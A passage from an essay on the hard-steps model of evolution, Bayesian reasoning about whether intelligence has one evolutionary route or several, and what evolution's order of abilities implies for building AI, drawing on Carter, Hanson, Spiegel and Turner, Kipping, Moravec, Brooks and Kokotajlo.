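The gaps between steps on Earth are more even than the model predicts. If five points fall at random on a line of 5.5 billion years, the longest of the six pieces averages about 2.2 billion years and the shortest about 150 million. The gaps on Earth differ only by a factor of two or three. This could be luck, but Hanson and Watson had proposed even spacing as a test for candidate steps, and people who know the model may favor steps that suit it. The fit is therefore weaker support for the model than it appears from the table.

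The table also shows why the early start of life is poor evidence that life starts easily. If several hard steps had to follow, observers would find an early start even if the origin of life was very unlikely. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) calls this early date "a selection effect, not a rate measurement".

The model limits how much luck the selection effect can hide. On planets where intelligence evolves, the chance that all n steps are complete by time t is (t/T)^n. Hanson calculated that with seven steps and 1.1 billion years remaining, only 21 percent of these planets would have finished as early as Earth did. With a hundred steps, the share would be less than one in a billion. So there may have been a few very unlikely steps, but probably not hundreds, and estimates have stayed small. Carter first suggested one or two hard steps, then five or six once it became clear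 that Earth would become uninhabitable before the Sun died. Watson gets three to six from the basic model.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude from this that if hard steps are typically about a billion years apart, it is very unlikely that more than one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The evolution of the human mind could still have depended on one very lucky step. Carter's own list included a "final breakthrough in cerebral development".

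That inference depends on steps being permanent. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, added disasters that can undo a step, for example by wiping out the organisms that had taken it. If disasters harm complex life more than simple life, hard steps cluster closer to the present. Some could then have occurred unrecognized in the past 500 million years, a span that includes the whole period in which large brains evolved.

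### Rare luck or a slow planet

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) made a fuller statistical case for Carter's conclusion in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. Earlier analyses had mostly used two dates, for the origin of life and the arrival of intelligence. The team added the origins of complex cells and sexual reproduction, according to *a lonely universe*, a review of the study in Inference. Using prior beliefs they considered plausible about the rates of these transitions, they concluded that the expected waiting times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, "perhaps by many orders of magnitude", which would make intelligent life exceptionally rare.

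That conclusion depends heavily on the priors, because the dates we observe for hard steps would be similar whether the steps typically take ten billion years or a trillion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say the result would change with very conservative priors, evidence that some of the transitions happened more than once, or another explanation for why they took so long.

Mills and colleagues offer the last two. They argue first that a step may look unique without being improbable. A small amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its photosynthetic parts from bacteria about 100 million years ago, separately from the much older event that gave rise to plants and algae. Only three photosynthetic species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, biologists would not know that this had happened twice. In other cases, the first lineage to take a step may have filled the available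 niche, or changed the planet so that no other lineage could take the step again. The origin of life may be an example, because life probably began without oxygen in the air, and photosynthesis later added it.

Mills and colleagues then attribute the delay to the slow development of the environment. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88 percent. The atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9 percent of Earth's history. Before then, people could not have evolved, even by luck. Carter had rejected the idea that intelligence evolves easily because he could think of no reason for such a long delay, and the lack of oxygen is a good reason. Mills and colleagues say they have shown only that the evidence doesn't require hard steps, not that there were none.

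Robin Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025) that the environment might have delayed each transition, but that it would then be a coincidence that the gaps between transitions are about as long as the time Earth has left. Hard steps would produce this pattern, but there is no obvious reason that a series of environmental delays would. He also thinks that the lack of visible alien civilizations needs explaining if no step is improbable.

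Hanson's point about spacing is fair, though the choice of candidates may explain some of the pattern. The oxygen explanation is also incomplete, because living things produced the oxygen. If the evolution of photosynthesis that releases oxygen was itself unlikely, a hard step partly caused the environmental delay. Watson combines the two ideas by treating each hard step as the start of a planet-wide change that takes hundreds of millions of years. This leaves less of the window for waiting for hard steps to occur, which reduces his estimate to two or three steps.

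Telescopes may help decide between these two views. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common or even universal on old Earth-like planets. Watson expects to find planets with air like the early Earth's but probably none with air like today's.

### Why clever crows and octopuses count

Most of these steps concern cells and atmospheres, so Shulman and Bostrom use convergent evolution to learn about brains. Under SSA with a reference class of civilizations, observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, along with everything it required, but not that anything similar evolved in other lineages. If evolving an animal as clever as a crow from a wormlike ancestor took extraordinary luck, most observers should find that the only clever animals on their planet belong to their own lineage.

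The calculation is the same as for sonar. Suppose one theory implies that 1 percent of planets with civilizations also have clever animals from distant lineages, and another implies that 90 percent do. Finding crows and octopuses on Earth then favors the second theory by a factor of 90. Our existence did not guarantee that result, so the selection effect largely does not apply to this evidence.

Evidence from other clever animals doesn't escape this selection effect entirely, since all of Earth's lineages share some of the same luck, such as a stable Sun and a planet that stayed habitable. Some later events may also have helped several lineages at once, such as the asteroid impact that wiped out the large dinosaurs and left room for both mammals and birds. Shulman and Bostrom think it fairly unlikely that this kind of luck matters to an engineer, who can build computers without a favorable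 climate. They worry more that a clever animal's brain may use methods that can't be extended to higher intelligence. A chess program can beat every human at chess, yet its methods don't easily adapt to other tasks, and a crow's brain might be limited in a similar way.

Shulman's slides set out three ways to interpret the clever animals:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once animals have nervous systems.
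- Crow-like or octopus-like intelligence evolves easily, but getting from there to human intelligence is a hard step.
- The common ancestor had an unusual nervous system that was easy to extend, and observers could evolve only on planets where such an ancestor existed.

If human-level intelligence evolves easily, the most likely reason only one lineage has reached it is that humans already occupy the niche. If there was instead a hard step after crow-level intelligence, it must be the single late step that Carter's model allows. Under both interpretations, the nervous system we share with crows and octopuses was unremarkable.

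It is harder to rule out that Earth's clever animals owe their intelligence to a special ancestor. Suppose early animals on different planets evolve many kinds of nervous system, and only one planet in a million gets a kind that small changes can turn into a large, flexible brain. On all the others, animals never become much cleverer than worms, so no observers evolve. On the rare planets that get the extensible kind, the early animal's descendants inherit it, and several lineages become clever. Every observer then lives on a planet with animals like crows and octopuses. We would therefore expect to find such animals on Earth whether extensible nervous systems arise everywhere or on one planet in a million.

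So convergence shows that it was probably not very hard for evolution to get from our wormlike ancestor to a crow, but leaves open how lucky it was that this ancestor evolved. Shulman and Bostrom mention that the luck could have been in evolving neurons or some obscure genetic mechanism that later brains depended on. Neither kind of luck would be obvious from a fossil or even a living worm.

The dates don't help much here either. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which nervous systems evolve quickly on nearly every planet, but the first kind to appear fills the niches and keeps out any better kind. A planet with a poor design is stuck with it, and one with a good design follows the same timetable it would have followed anyway. Hanson calls this a "try-once" step because the planet gets only one chance. Carter's model covers steps that have repeated chances to occur, so it can't be used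 to detect this one.

Comb jellies would be a useful test if they evolved neurons separately. They lack intelligence, as we would expect if most nervous systems are hard to extend, but we can't infer from a single case what proportion would fail to lead to intelligence. Shulman concludes that under SSA the evidence from evolution should change our beliefs only moderately, and that the answer still depends on what we believed beforehand.

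### Whether our path was improbable and whether it is the only one

Even if our ancestor was very lucky and almost every other nervous system fails to lead to high intelligence, other paths could exist. Suppose there is only one route to human-level intelligence, and evolution completes it on one planet in a trillion. Now suppose there are a thousand routes, each using a different kind of brain and each completed on one planet in 10^15. Intelligence is equally rare in both cases, and observers in both look back on a single successful history. Intelligence could also evolve on nearly every planet with life and still have only one path, because only one kind of brain works.

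People confuse these questions when they infer from Earth's hard steps that intelligence is rare in general. The science site Sciworthy notes that the conclusion of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumes intelligence can arise only by the route it took on Earth. Because the study assumes a single path, it can't be evidence for one. Lineweaver made a similar objection in his review. According to a letter from Hanson in Inference, Lineweaver seems to accept that humans were unlikely to have evolved by now, but denies that this tells us about other planets, where evolution may not go through the same transitions.

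Lineweaver's objection is sound as far as it goes, but our late arrival is some evidence about other routes to intelligence. If evolution on planets like Earth had any quick and reliable route, most observers would have evolved that way and would find themselves on younger planets. Unless the environment caused the delay, there is probably no such route. This is evidence against easy alternatives that evolution could reach from the chemistry and early life of a planet like ours. There could still be any number of difficult ones, and the date of our arrival is no evidence about designs that an engineer could build but evolution could never reach.

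## Calculate how far the evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a few cases from Earth should change a belief about the number of routes to high intelligence. Here, an architecture means a kind of brain described at a stated level, such as its circuit plan. Suppose you think it equally likely that only one architecture can produce high intelligence and that two can. Your odds after seeing the evidence are your earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

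### Starting from even odds

Suppose the two architectures are A and B. Before anything evolves, you give 25 percent to "only A works", 25 percent to "only B works" and 50 percent to "both work". Then high intelligence evolves once, through A, which rules out "only B works". Given that it evolves once, it was certain to evolve through A if only A works, and had a 50 percent chance of doing so if both work. "Only A works" therefore rises to 50 percent and "both work" stays at 50 percent, so the probability that only one architecture works is still 50 percent.

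Nobody predicted A, and we gave that name to whichever architecture appeared first. Some architecture was going to appear first under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, objects to treating known facts as certain and gives the example of a coin that has landed heads three times. The tosses are over, but they are still evidence about whether the coin is fair. He is right about the coin, but the calculation above already starts before any brain evolved. If his objection changes anything here, it weakens the single-path claim. When each route depends on rare luck, intelligence is about twice as likely to evolve with two routes as with one, so the fact that it evolved would favor two.

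More cases can strengthen the single-path claim. Suppose high intelligence evolves three times independently, always with the same architecture. If only one architecture works, the match was certain. If two work and evolution reaches both equally easily, the second and third cases each had a 1/2 chance of matching the first, so the probability that all three match is 1/4. The likelihood ratio is 4, which raises the probability of the single-path claim from 50 to 80 percent. If the alternative were ten equally easy architectures instead of two, it would rise to 99 percent.

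But evolution builds from the parts it has, which will make some architectures much easier to reach than others. If evolution is nine times as likely to reach one of the two architectures as the other, the probability that three cases match is 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73, and the probability of the claim rises only to about 58 percent. Raising it to 80 percent would take about thirteen independent matches.

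| Evidence | Probability if one works | Probability if two work | Single-path claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Two matching cases, equally easy | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Three matching cases, equally easy | 1 | 0.25 | 80% |
| Three matching cases, one nine times easier | 1 | 0.73 | 58% |
| Three matching cases, one 99 times easier | 1 | 0.97 | 51% |
| Two cases that differ, equally easy | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |

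If evolution can't reach the second architecture at all, the claim stays at 50 percent no matter how many cases match, because evolved brains would look the same whether or not that architecture worked. The result also depends on the starting probability. If evolution could reach both architectures equally easily, someone who started at 10 percent would move to 31 percent after three matches.

In the last row, a single independent case with a different architecture refutes the claim at that level of description, however many matches came before it. The intelligence of crows, for example, refuted the idea that only a six-layered neocortex can support the intelligence of a monkey. But a researcher might mistake two versions of one architecture for two architectures. If that happens 5 percent of the time, the probability of the claim falls to about 9 percent rather than zero. This is why it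 matters so much whether clusters of neurons compute in the same way as layers.

### What one case leaves open

You can also ask what share of origins, q, would take another route if evolution started over many times. The chance that n independent cases all take the route you named is (1 − q)^n. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5 percent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The bound is 95 percent after one case and 63 percent after three. So even if all three cases took the named route, most origins could still take another. You would need 59 such cases to get the bound below 5 percent.

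Even the 95 percent bound assumes that you named the route before you saw the case. If there were a hundred equally common routes, every civilization would have taken a route that 99 percent of civilizations did not take.

In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, Hannun (2021) argues that simulated evolution deserves more investment and considers where a simulation should start. He notes that on Earth, large multicellular organisms took billions of years to appear and humans followed fairly soon after, so he suggests starting at something like multicellularity. He calls this induction from "a sample size of one". It is a reasonable way to choose an experiment, but we have observed each of those waiting times only once, and on another planet the long waits might have come at different stages.

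A Bayesian can turn the same single case into a prediction. Laplace's rule treats every value of q as equally likely beforehand. After s matches in n cases, the chance that the next case also matches is (s + 1)/(n + 2), so one match in one case gives 2/3. Jeffreys's prior puts more weight on values of q near 0 and 1, which changes the formula to (s + 1/2)/(n + 1) and the answer to 3/4. The Haldane prior puts even more weight near 0 and 1. The astronomer Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, explains the reasoning behind it. An outcome is probably either very rare or nearly universal, since it would take fine tuning for it to happen about half the time. Applied here, the Haldane prior would give s/n, so a single match would make the next one certain.

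The same observation has now led to 2/3, 3/4 and certainty, entirely because each person started from different assumptions. None of these numbers is the probability that only one route exists. Laplace's rule assigns zero probability to q being exactly zero, so someone who uses it could see a million matches and still not accept the single-path claim.

A single case does provide some evidence about which route is more common. In another example from Brewer and colleagues, their prisoner Alice knows she was born in Wales but has no idea how many people live there or in the United States. If she starts with every split of the two populations equally likely, her birthplace raises the probability that Wales has more people from 1/2 to 3/4. Her reasoning is correct, even though the United States has far more people. Someone born in Monaco could reach the same conclusion about Monaco. Brewer and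 colleagues point out that misleading data are a normal risk in statistics, and that most people don't come from tiny countries. For the same reason, humans probably took one of the more common routes to intelligence, but we might have taken a rare one.

### Discounting for shared ancestry

The calculations so far assume independent cases. To show what goes wrong when cases are not independent, Brewer and colleagues imagine Alice meeting Bob. If he were a random person, his birthplace would be a second piece of evidence. But if she meets him in Wales, he is probably Welsh too, so she learns little from hearing that he is.

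Statisticians have a standard correction for correlated cases. If every pair of cases has a correlation of r, then n cases count as about n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.5, three cases count as 1.5, which lowers the single-path claim in the equal-ease calculation from 80 percent to about 59 percent. With r = 0.9, they count as 1.07, which lowers it to about 51 percent. These figures are only a rough guide, because the formula was made for averages and nobody has measured r for brains.

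The similar circuits of birds and mammals are the best evidence for a narrow path at the level of circuits. If they were two independent matches, the probability of the claim would be 67 percent. With r = 0.5, they count as only 1.33 independent cases, and the probability falls to about 56 percent. It falls further if those circuits were the easiest to build from an inherited pallium. Shared ancestry does not weaken a counterexample in the same way, because two lineages that inherited the same parts and still ended up with different architectures show that both architectures work.

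### When the first success blocks the others

The single-path claim also draws support from the fact that no other lineage has reached human-level intelligence. If another route exists, one possible explanation is pre-emption, in which the first lineage to succeed prevents later ones from doing so.

Suppose a second route, if it exists, would have produced a second success by now with a probability of 0.9 if nothing blocked it. The chance of seeing none would then be 0.1, and seeing none should raise our confidence in the single-path claim from 50 to 91 percent. But if the first success blocks the second nine times out of ten, the chance of seeing none is 0.91, and our confidence should rise only to 52 percent. If the first success always blocks the second, we would see one success either way and should not change our minds.

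Time can have the same effect without any blocking. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old. If a rival typically followed 10 million years after the first success, the chance that one had already appeared would be only about 3 percent. Whichever lineage arrived first would therefore probably still be alone when it began to ask why there were no others.

Mills and colleagues describe a case in which two routes seem to have survived pre-emption. Bacteria evolved ways of living on light at least twice, once using the pigment retinal and once using chlorophyll. According to modeling by Anthony Burnetti and William Ratcliff, one system gets more energy per unit of light and the other gets more per unit of protein. Each keeps out newcomers of its own kind, but neither can take over the whole niche. If one system had been good at both, biologists might know of only one way to live on light and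 might well have concluded that no other was possible.

Other successes may also have disappeared. In *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, Vermeij (2006) questioned whether supposedly unique events in the history of life happened only once. Live Science reports that he compared 23 of them with 55 innovations that evolved repeatedly. Most of the unique ones were more than half a billion years old, as we would expect if evidence of other examples had been lost over time. Mills and colleagues report that he also found that 50 to 75 percent of the groups with a certain recent innovation contain five or fewer species in the fossil record, and groups that small can easily die out and leave no trace.

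This explanation works less well for human intelligence, because human language was the only item on Vermeij's list that was both unique and recent. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, and that our ancestors then drove the others to extinction. That would make humans less special, but those relatives had primate brains like ours, so they wouldn't count as a second architecture. Pre-emption is a better reason not to infer much from the absence of rivals. Nobody knows how often it happens, though, so any estimate of how much to correct for it is a guess.

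### A published case: how easily life begins

Astronomers have had a similar argument about the origin of life, and have worked it out in more detail. Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, and many people infer that it starts easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, tested that inference. They assumed that life arises on a suitable planet at some unknown constant rate λ. They also allowed for the selection effect that life had to start early enough for observers to evolve by now. The probability of the evidence is then

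(1 − e^(−λa)) / (1 − e^(−λb))

where a is the time within which life did start and b is the time within which it had to start. If λ is very large, this is close to 1. If λ is very small, it is close to a/b, and it stays there however much smaller λ becomes. The early start therefore can't favor a high rate over a tiny one by more than b/a, and it can't distinguish life starting once per galaxy from life starting once in the observable universe.

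With optimistic dates, a is 0.2 billion years and b is 3 billion, so the ratio b/a is 15. By convention, a ratio above 10 counts as strong evidence. With conservative dates, a is 0.8 billion years and b is 0.9 billion, so the ratio is about 1.1, which is practically no evidence.

Spiegel and Turner then tried three priors, or ways of spreading belief before seeing the evidence, on rates from 0.001 to 1,000 per billion years. All three can pass for open-mindedness:

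- Giving every rate equal weight makes rates below one per billion years very improbable from the start, and they remain so.
- Giving every average waiting time equal weight makes rates above one per billion years very improbable from the start, and they remain so too.
- Giving every order of magnitude equal weight, which Spiegel and Turner prefer, starts the low rates at 50 percent. With the optimistic dates, the evidence lowers them to about 12 percent.

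The first two priors lead to opposite conclusions from the same fact. An earlier analysis by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded that life probably starts easily. Spiegel and Turner found that this analysis contained a hidden prior much like the first one, which accounted for most of the result. They also calculated that a second, independent origin of life, such as one on Mars, would be much stronger evidence that life starts easily, because our existence didn't require it.

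Kipping replied in 2020 with a method that does not need a prior on the rate. He compares two extremes, one where life starts very quickly and one where it starts very slowly, and finds the smallest likelihood ratio between them across all possible values for the time needed to evolve intelligence. For an early start, this ratio is T/(2t), where T is how long Earth stays suitable for intelligent life and t is how far into that period the first evidence of life appears. The 2 halves the ratio because, if life and intelligence are both slow to arise, life is the earlier of two random dates, which makes an early start less surprising. With T at 5.3 billion years and microfossils from 0.94 billion years into that period, the ratio is 2.8. Using disputed carbon traces from 0.3 billion years instead raises it to 8.7.

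*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) reports that the ratio reaches 13. The new figure depends on a study that dates the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago. Kipping warns that this date may be wrong, and that planets with conditions like the early Earth's could be rare.

His reply answers the complaint that the result depends on a guess about how long intelligence takes, but the final answer still depends on the prior. A ratio of 13 moves someone from even odds to 93 percent confidence in an easy start, while someone who began at a thousand to one against would still be 77 to one against. Brewer and colleagues show that the competing formulas in this debate are compatible and differ in which facts they take as given. The researchers still conclude that life's early start does not rule out very low rates.

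For intelligence, Kipping's 2020 analysis slightly favors the opposite conclusion, with odds of about 3:2 that it would rarely evolve again on a planet like Earth. That is weak evidence even about how often intelligence evolves, which was his question. One human-level success gives a likelihood ratio of 1 for hypotheses about how many architectures can support intelligence, so it leaves the prior unchanged.

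### Common errors and their signs

- Using the same case to suggest the claim and to confirm it. The argument would be just as convincing if a different kind of brain had come first.
- Counting relatives as independent successes. The total goes up whenever someone adds a species, so ravens, crows and jays become three cases.
- Mistaking ease for necessity. There is a count of matching cases, but no estimate of how hard the alternatives were to evolve.
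- Treating missing rivals as failures. Nobody says when a rival should have appeared, or whether the first success left room for it.
- Hiding the prior. The conclusion changes when someone restates a rate as a waiting time.
- Answering a different question. A 2/3 chance that the next origin takes the same route becomes a 2/3 chance that no other route exists.
- Changing the level of description after a counterexample. The claim is about cortical layers until someone mentions crows, and then it is about circuits.

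## Ask what carries over from evolution to engineering

Evolution could only produce designs that some lineage could reach by small steps, but engineers may be able to build others. About forty years ago, two roboticists nevertheless advised engineers to follow evolution's order and build machines that move around in the world before machines that reason. Their advice implies a prediction about which abilities machines would acquire first, and we can now compare that prediction with what happened.

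### The case for starting with movement

In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, Moravec (1980) argued by analogy with evolution that roving vehicles are "on the direct path to human equivalence". Plants and animals that stay in one place have neither image-forming eyes nor complex nervous systems, whereas at least three mobile lineages became fairly intelligent: the line from fish to mammals, the birds, and the cephalopods, whose mollusk relatives are mostly slow, nearly blind shellfish. He reasoned that animals that travel keep meeting new situations and so benefit from general methods, while those that stay put can manage with specialized ones.

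This is a better argument than the one about livers, because Moravec compared animals with and without the feature and gave a reason for the difference. But his reason concerns what natural selection favors. A clam that could plan well couldn't carry out its plans and would waste energy on its brain. Intelligent clams would therefore be rare even if an immobile intelligence were easy to build. A computer in a data center can be useful without moving, because people bring it problems and act on its answers.

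In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) wrote that animals have been improving their senses and muscle control for about a billion years and common-sense reasoning for perhaps a million, while deep abstract thinking is a cultural invention a few thousand years old. He compared abstract thinking to Samuel Johnson's dancing dog, which amazes people because it can dance at all. His own work had taught him how hard the older skills were. The Stanford Cart, a robot he programmed in the 1970s, moved a meter at a time, computed for about fifteen minutes before each move, and took about five hours to cross a large room.

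Moravec blamed slow computers and estimated when they would be fast enough. He assumed that the brain's visual cortex does as much computing for its size as the retina, which gave a figure of 10,000 simple retinal operations, such as finding the edges in an image, per second. A typical computer did 30 an hour. He concluded that computers were 100,000 times too slow for vision and a million times too slow for a whole brain. Since computers had been getting a thousand times faster per dollar every decade, he expected human equivalence in twenty years, around 2004, and fair skill at seeing and moving in less than ten. Neither forecast came true on time. He had also converted 10,000 operations a second to 3 million an hour instead of 36 million, but correcting this adds less than four years.

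Moravec also expected mobile robots to become more like animals. In one imagined example, a robot called Uranus has to fetch a cup from behind the third door in a hall. It miscounts because it doesn't recognize a door covered in posters, and it heads through a door that leads to a staircase. A cliff-detecting program running in the background then takes control and backs the robot away. A bystander might say that the robot took fright and forgot its errand. Moravec calls the resemblance between the robot, an octopus and a vertebrate convergent evolution. But the robot's designer already knew how animals react to danger, so the robot is hardly an independent case.

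Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar argument in his 1987 paper *Intelligence without Representation*. In his timeline, single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates about 550 million years ago, mammals 250 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. On these figures, humans have existed for less than a tenth of one percent of the history of life, and writing is less than 5,000 years old. Brooks inferred that problem-solving, language, expert knowledge and reason must all be fairly simple once a creature can move around, sense its surroundings and survive.

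Brooks built his robots in the order he recommended, starting with a layer of control that might only avoid obstacles. The next layer might make the robot wander, and another might send it exploring. Each layer connected sensing directly to action, without a central model of the world. In *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, Jordanous (2020) quotes Brooks's "very approximate hand waving model of evolution", in which new parts accumulate on top of old ones and may interfere with them.

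Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, still wanted to build intelligence from the bottom up, in the order evolution did, but warned against copying animals' designs too closely. Evolution patched animals together from systems that already worked, so their solutions may be "terribly suboptimal". Just as animals have leftover structures in their digestive systems and skeletons, they probably have leftover circuits in their brains, and an engineer who copied those would waste time.

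Neither man ruled out other routes. Moravec ended his 1980 argument by suggesting that mobility may mark "one route to the same goal for machines". In 1984 he called repeating the evolution of mobile animals "the surest bet", because several nervous systems had become intelligent independently. But he allowed that programs for narrow problems might grow into general ones, and he thought the two approaches would most likely meet in the middle. This view is closest to the forecasting version of the single-path claim, with some hedging.

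If the long evolution of sensing and movement means that they are hard, and the short evolution of reasoning means that it is easy, we should expect machines to reason first, because engineers usually finish easy tasks before hard ones. Moravec and Brooks instead recommend building sensing and movement first, which follows only if reasoning also depends on them. Evolution can't show that it does, because an animal that could reason but couldn't find food would starve. Movement therefore had to come first in animals whether or not reasoning depends on it.

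### What machines learned first

Turing had considered the problem in 1948. According to Brooks, he gave language learning as an example of something a machine would need a body to do, and thought it depended too much on sense organs and movement to be practical. He recommended games and codebreaking, which need little contact with the outside world.

He was right about games, but machines without arms or legs later learned languages. The table compares Moravec's timeline with the dates when machines acquired the same abilities.

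| Ability | Time in evolution or culture | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and muscle control | About a billion years | Good image recognition in the 2010s, but handling of unfamiliar objects is still undependable |
| Common-sense reasoning | About a million years | Fairly good in the 2020s |
| Abstract reasoning | A few thousand years | Arithmetic in the 1940s, proofs and games in the 1950s |

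Machines came close to reversing evolution's order. The bottom row wouldn't have surprised Moravec, who had noticed that computers did well at things people find difficult and badly at things a toddler can do, which is now called Moravec's paradox. The history counts against his advice more than his observation, because the systems that now converse, write programs and prove theorems were not developed from roving robots. They came from networks that learned mainly from human text. Brooks later co-founded iRobot, whose Roomba vacuum cleaners navigated millions of homes with fairly simple reactions, but nobody has developed a robot like that into one that reasons.

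Robots have improved a great deal too. In 2026, driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, four-legged robots walk over rough ground, and robots with arms can fold laundry or clear a table in demonstrations. But nobody seems to have shown a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and work there all day as dependably as a person. Factories have used robot arms since the 1960s, but as Moravec explained, an arm on an assembly line works under nearly identical conditions every time, so specialized methods are enough.

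The comparison is a little unfair to robots. A programmer who gets bad code from a language model can run it, find the error and ask again, but a robot that drops a glass can't undo the mistake. Robots are also short of data, because the web contains trillions of words but very little about how hard a hand has to press on a wet plate. If much better data soon made robots dexterous, their slow progress would have had little to do with the billion years that animals spent evolving the same skills.

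Many robotics groups now start with a network trained on images and text, then teach it to control a robot. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, could choose a rock as an improvised hammer using what it had learned from the web. So in machines, knowledge acquired through language has helped with movement, the reverse of the dependence Moravec and Brooks expected.

Someone who still favors evolution's order could reply that language models learn from text written by people with bodies, so the models may have received the results of physical experience secondhand. That is plausible, but it means an engineer can skip the physical stage if someone else has been through it. A defender of this order could also say that the present approach will stall before AGI because some intellectual abilities need direct physical experience. Nobody can rule this out yet. To make the claim testable, the defender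 should name an intellectual task that a machine without a body will fail at, before a machine succeeds at it.

### Why evolutionary time is a poor measure of difficulty

A trait may take a billion years to evolve because the problem is hard, because no series of useful small steps led to the trait, because the air lacked oxygen, or because no animal would have benefited from it. Only the first reason needs to worry an engineer.

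In Brooks's timeline, for example, about a billion years passed between the first cells and the first photosynthetic plants. Engineers built a practical silicon solar cell about 115 years after the 1839 discovery that light can produce a current. Solar panels can't grow or repair themselves, but people don't need them to. A typical panel now converts about a fifth of the sunlight that reaches it into electricity, while most crops store only a percent or two as chemical energy.

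Lineages also get stuck at local optima, as vertebrates did with their eyes. The nerve fibers run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which causes a blind spot. As Moravec notes, an octopus's optic nerve connects to the back of the retina, so octopuses have no blind spot. An engineer who noticed this problem in a camera would turn the sensor around in the next model. Vertebrates have kept their design for some 500 million years, probably because a partly reversed eye would have been worse than either design.

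Intelligence burdens animals in ways that it doesn't burden machines. Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* considers a brain ten times the size of ours, which would make birth harder, make the animal less mobile and use ten times the energy. That is about 200 watts, roughly twice what a resting person's whole body uses. An engineer could supply the same power for a few cents an hour. Elephants and sperm whales have much larger brains than ours, so these burdens don't rule out large brains in every animal, but they create strong selection pressure for compact designs.

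The genome limits what parents can pass on. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits at two bits each. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, so even one bit for each would take about 17,000 times more information than the genome holds. Genes can therefore specify only general rules for growing a brain, and experience has to shape much of the detail. Repeating one small circuit many times takes fewer instructions than specifying each circuit separately. This might be part of the reason birds and mammals both do it, in which case engineers may learn nothing from the similarity about what intelligence requires.

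Engineers can store the strength of every connection in a trained network and copy them all into a million machines. An animal's learned connections die with it, and its young have to start again, though in some species they get some help from teaching. This may be part of the reason brains need to learn quickly from few examples. If a machine takes thousands of years of simulated practice to learn a skill, engineers can copy the result into other machines without repeating the practice.

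Natural selection doesn't favor intelligence as such, but engineers can select for it directly. They can also combine parts from unrelated systems and finance a project for years before it produces anything useful.

Kokotajlo uses several of these differences to argue that the brain's complexity doesn't show that transformative AI must be far off. Transformative AI is usually defined as AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and it need not be AGI. He argues that even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain would be enough, our brains would still look the way they do. Natural selection favored saving space and energy, and evolution was testing millions of variants anyway, so accumulating clever shortcuts took little extra search. He adds that much of the brain's complexity may contribute little to animals' abilities and may exist instead to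 make them pursue survival and reproduction, since even an extremely capable animal would leave no descendants if it had no interest in mating.

In Bayesian terms, he is saying that the likelihood ratio is close to 1. If intelligence requires a complicated brain, we were certain to find that ours is complicated. If it doesn't, we were still very likely to, say 95 percent. The ratio is then about 1.05, which would raise someone's confidence that intelligence requires a complicated brain from 50 percent to 51 percent. This seems right about complexity in general. It shows that we can't settle the question by looking at a complicated brain, but it doesn't show that a simple network would be enough.

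Kokotajlo concludes that anyone who cites a feature of the brain as an obstacle has to argue that advanced AI probably needs the feature, and that engineers won't get it fairly soon after they can build large enough networks and train them for long enough. His example is learning from little data. It is a weak argument to point out only that people need fewer examples than machines do. A better argument is that an AI which runs companies or designs new chips must learn from few examples, because there is little data about such work and mistakes are expensive. This argument also includes the claims that decades of research haven't produced this ability and that larger networks improve too slowly to close the gap.

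He calls this a good argument but doesn't accept it, partly because he made up its factual claims for illustration and suspects that some are false. One reader later pointed to EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play each, as a sign that the problem was easier than people thought. Atari games are much simpler than running a company, so the example weakens the claim about decades of failure but doesn't refute the rest of the argument.

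### What evolution's trials may have found

Evolution's main advantage over engineers is the number of trials. Biologists estimate that about 10^19 insects are alive at any time. With one generation a year for 400 million years, that makes 4 × 10^27 insect lives. A laboratory that trained a million networks a day for a century would complete fewer than 4 × 10^10.

The difference is smaller than it looks from the numbers. Most of those insects had no new kind of brain to test, and each affected later generations mainly through how many offspring it left. Training gets far more information from each trial, because backpropagation computes a correction for every connection in the network. But a search that long may have found useful things that nobody would think to look for. Brooks thought engineers had to design carefully how the parts of a creature interact, whereas evolution could perhaps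 do without this because it had such long periods and so many individuals to work with.

It is often hard to tell whether an evolved trait is a discovery or a leftover. Sleep leaves an animal nearly defenseless for hours, yet almost every animal studied sleeps, so it must do something valuable. It probably helps maintain living cells, which a computer chip doesn't have. It also seems to help sort and strengthen memories, and a machine that learns continuously might need something similar. DeepMind's Atari program borrowed this idea for its replay of past experience. Brooks's warning about vestigial circuits is sound, but it doesn't help an engineer identify them.

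Engineers may not need every one of evolution's discoveries, either. Kokotajlo mentions that there is still no comprehensive aerodynamic theory of flapping, and airplane designers don't need one.

### What the comparison with flight supports

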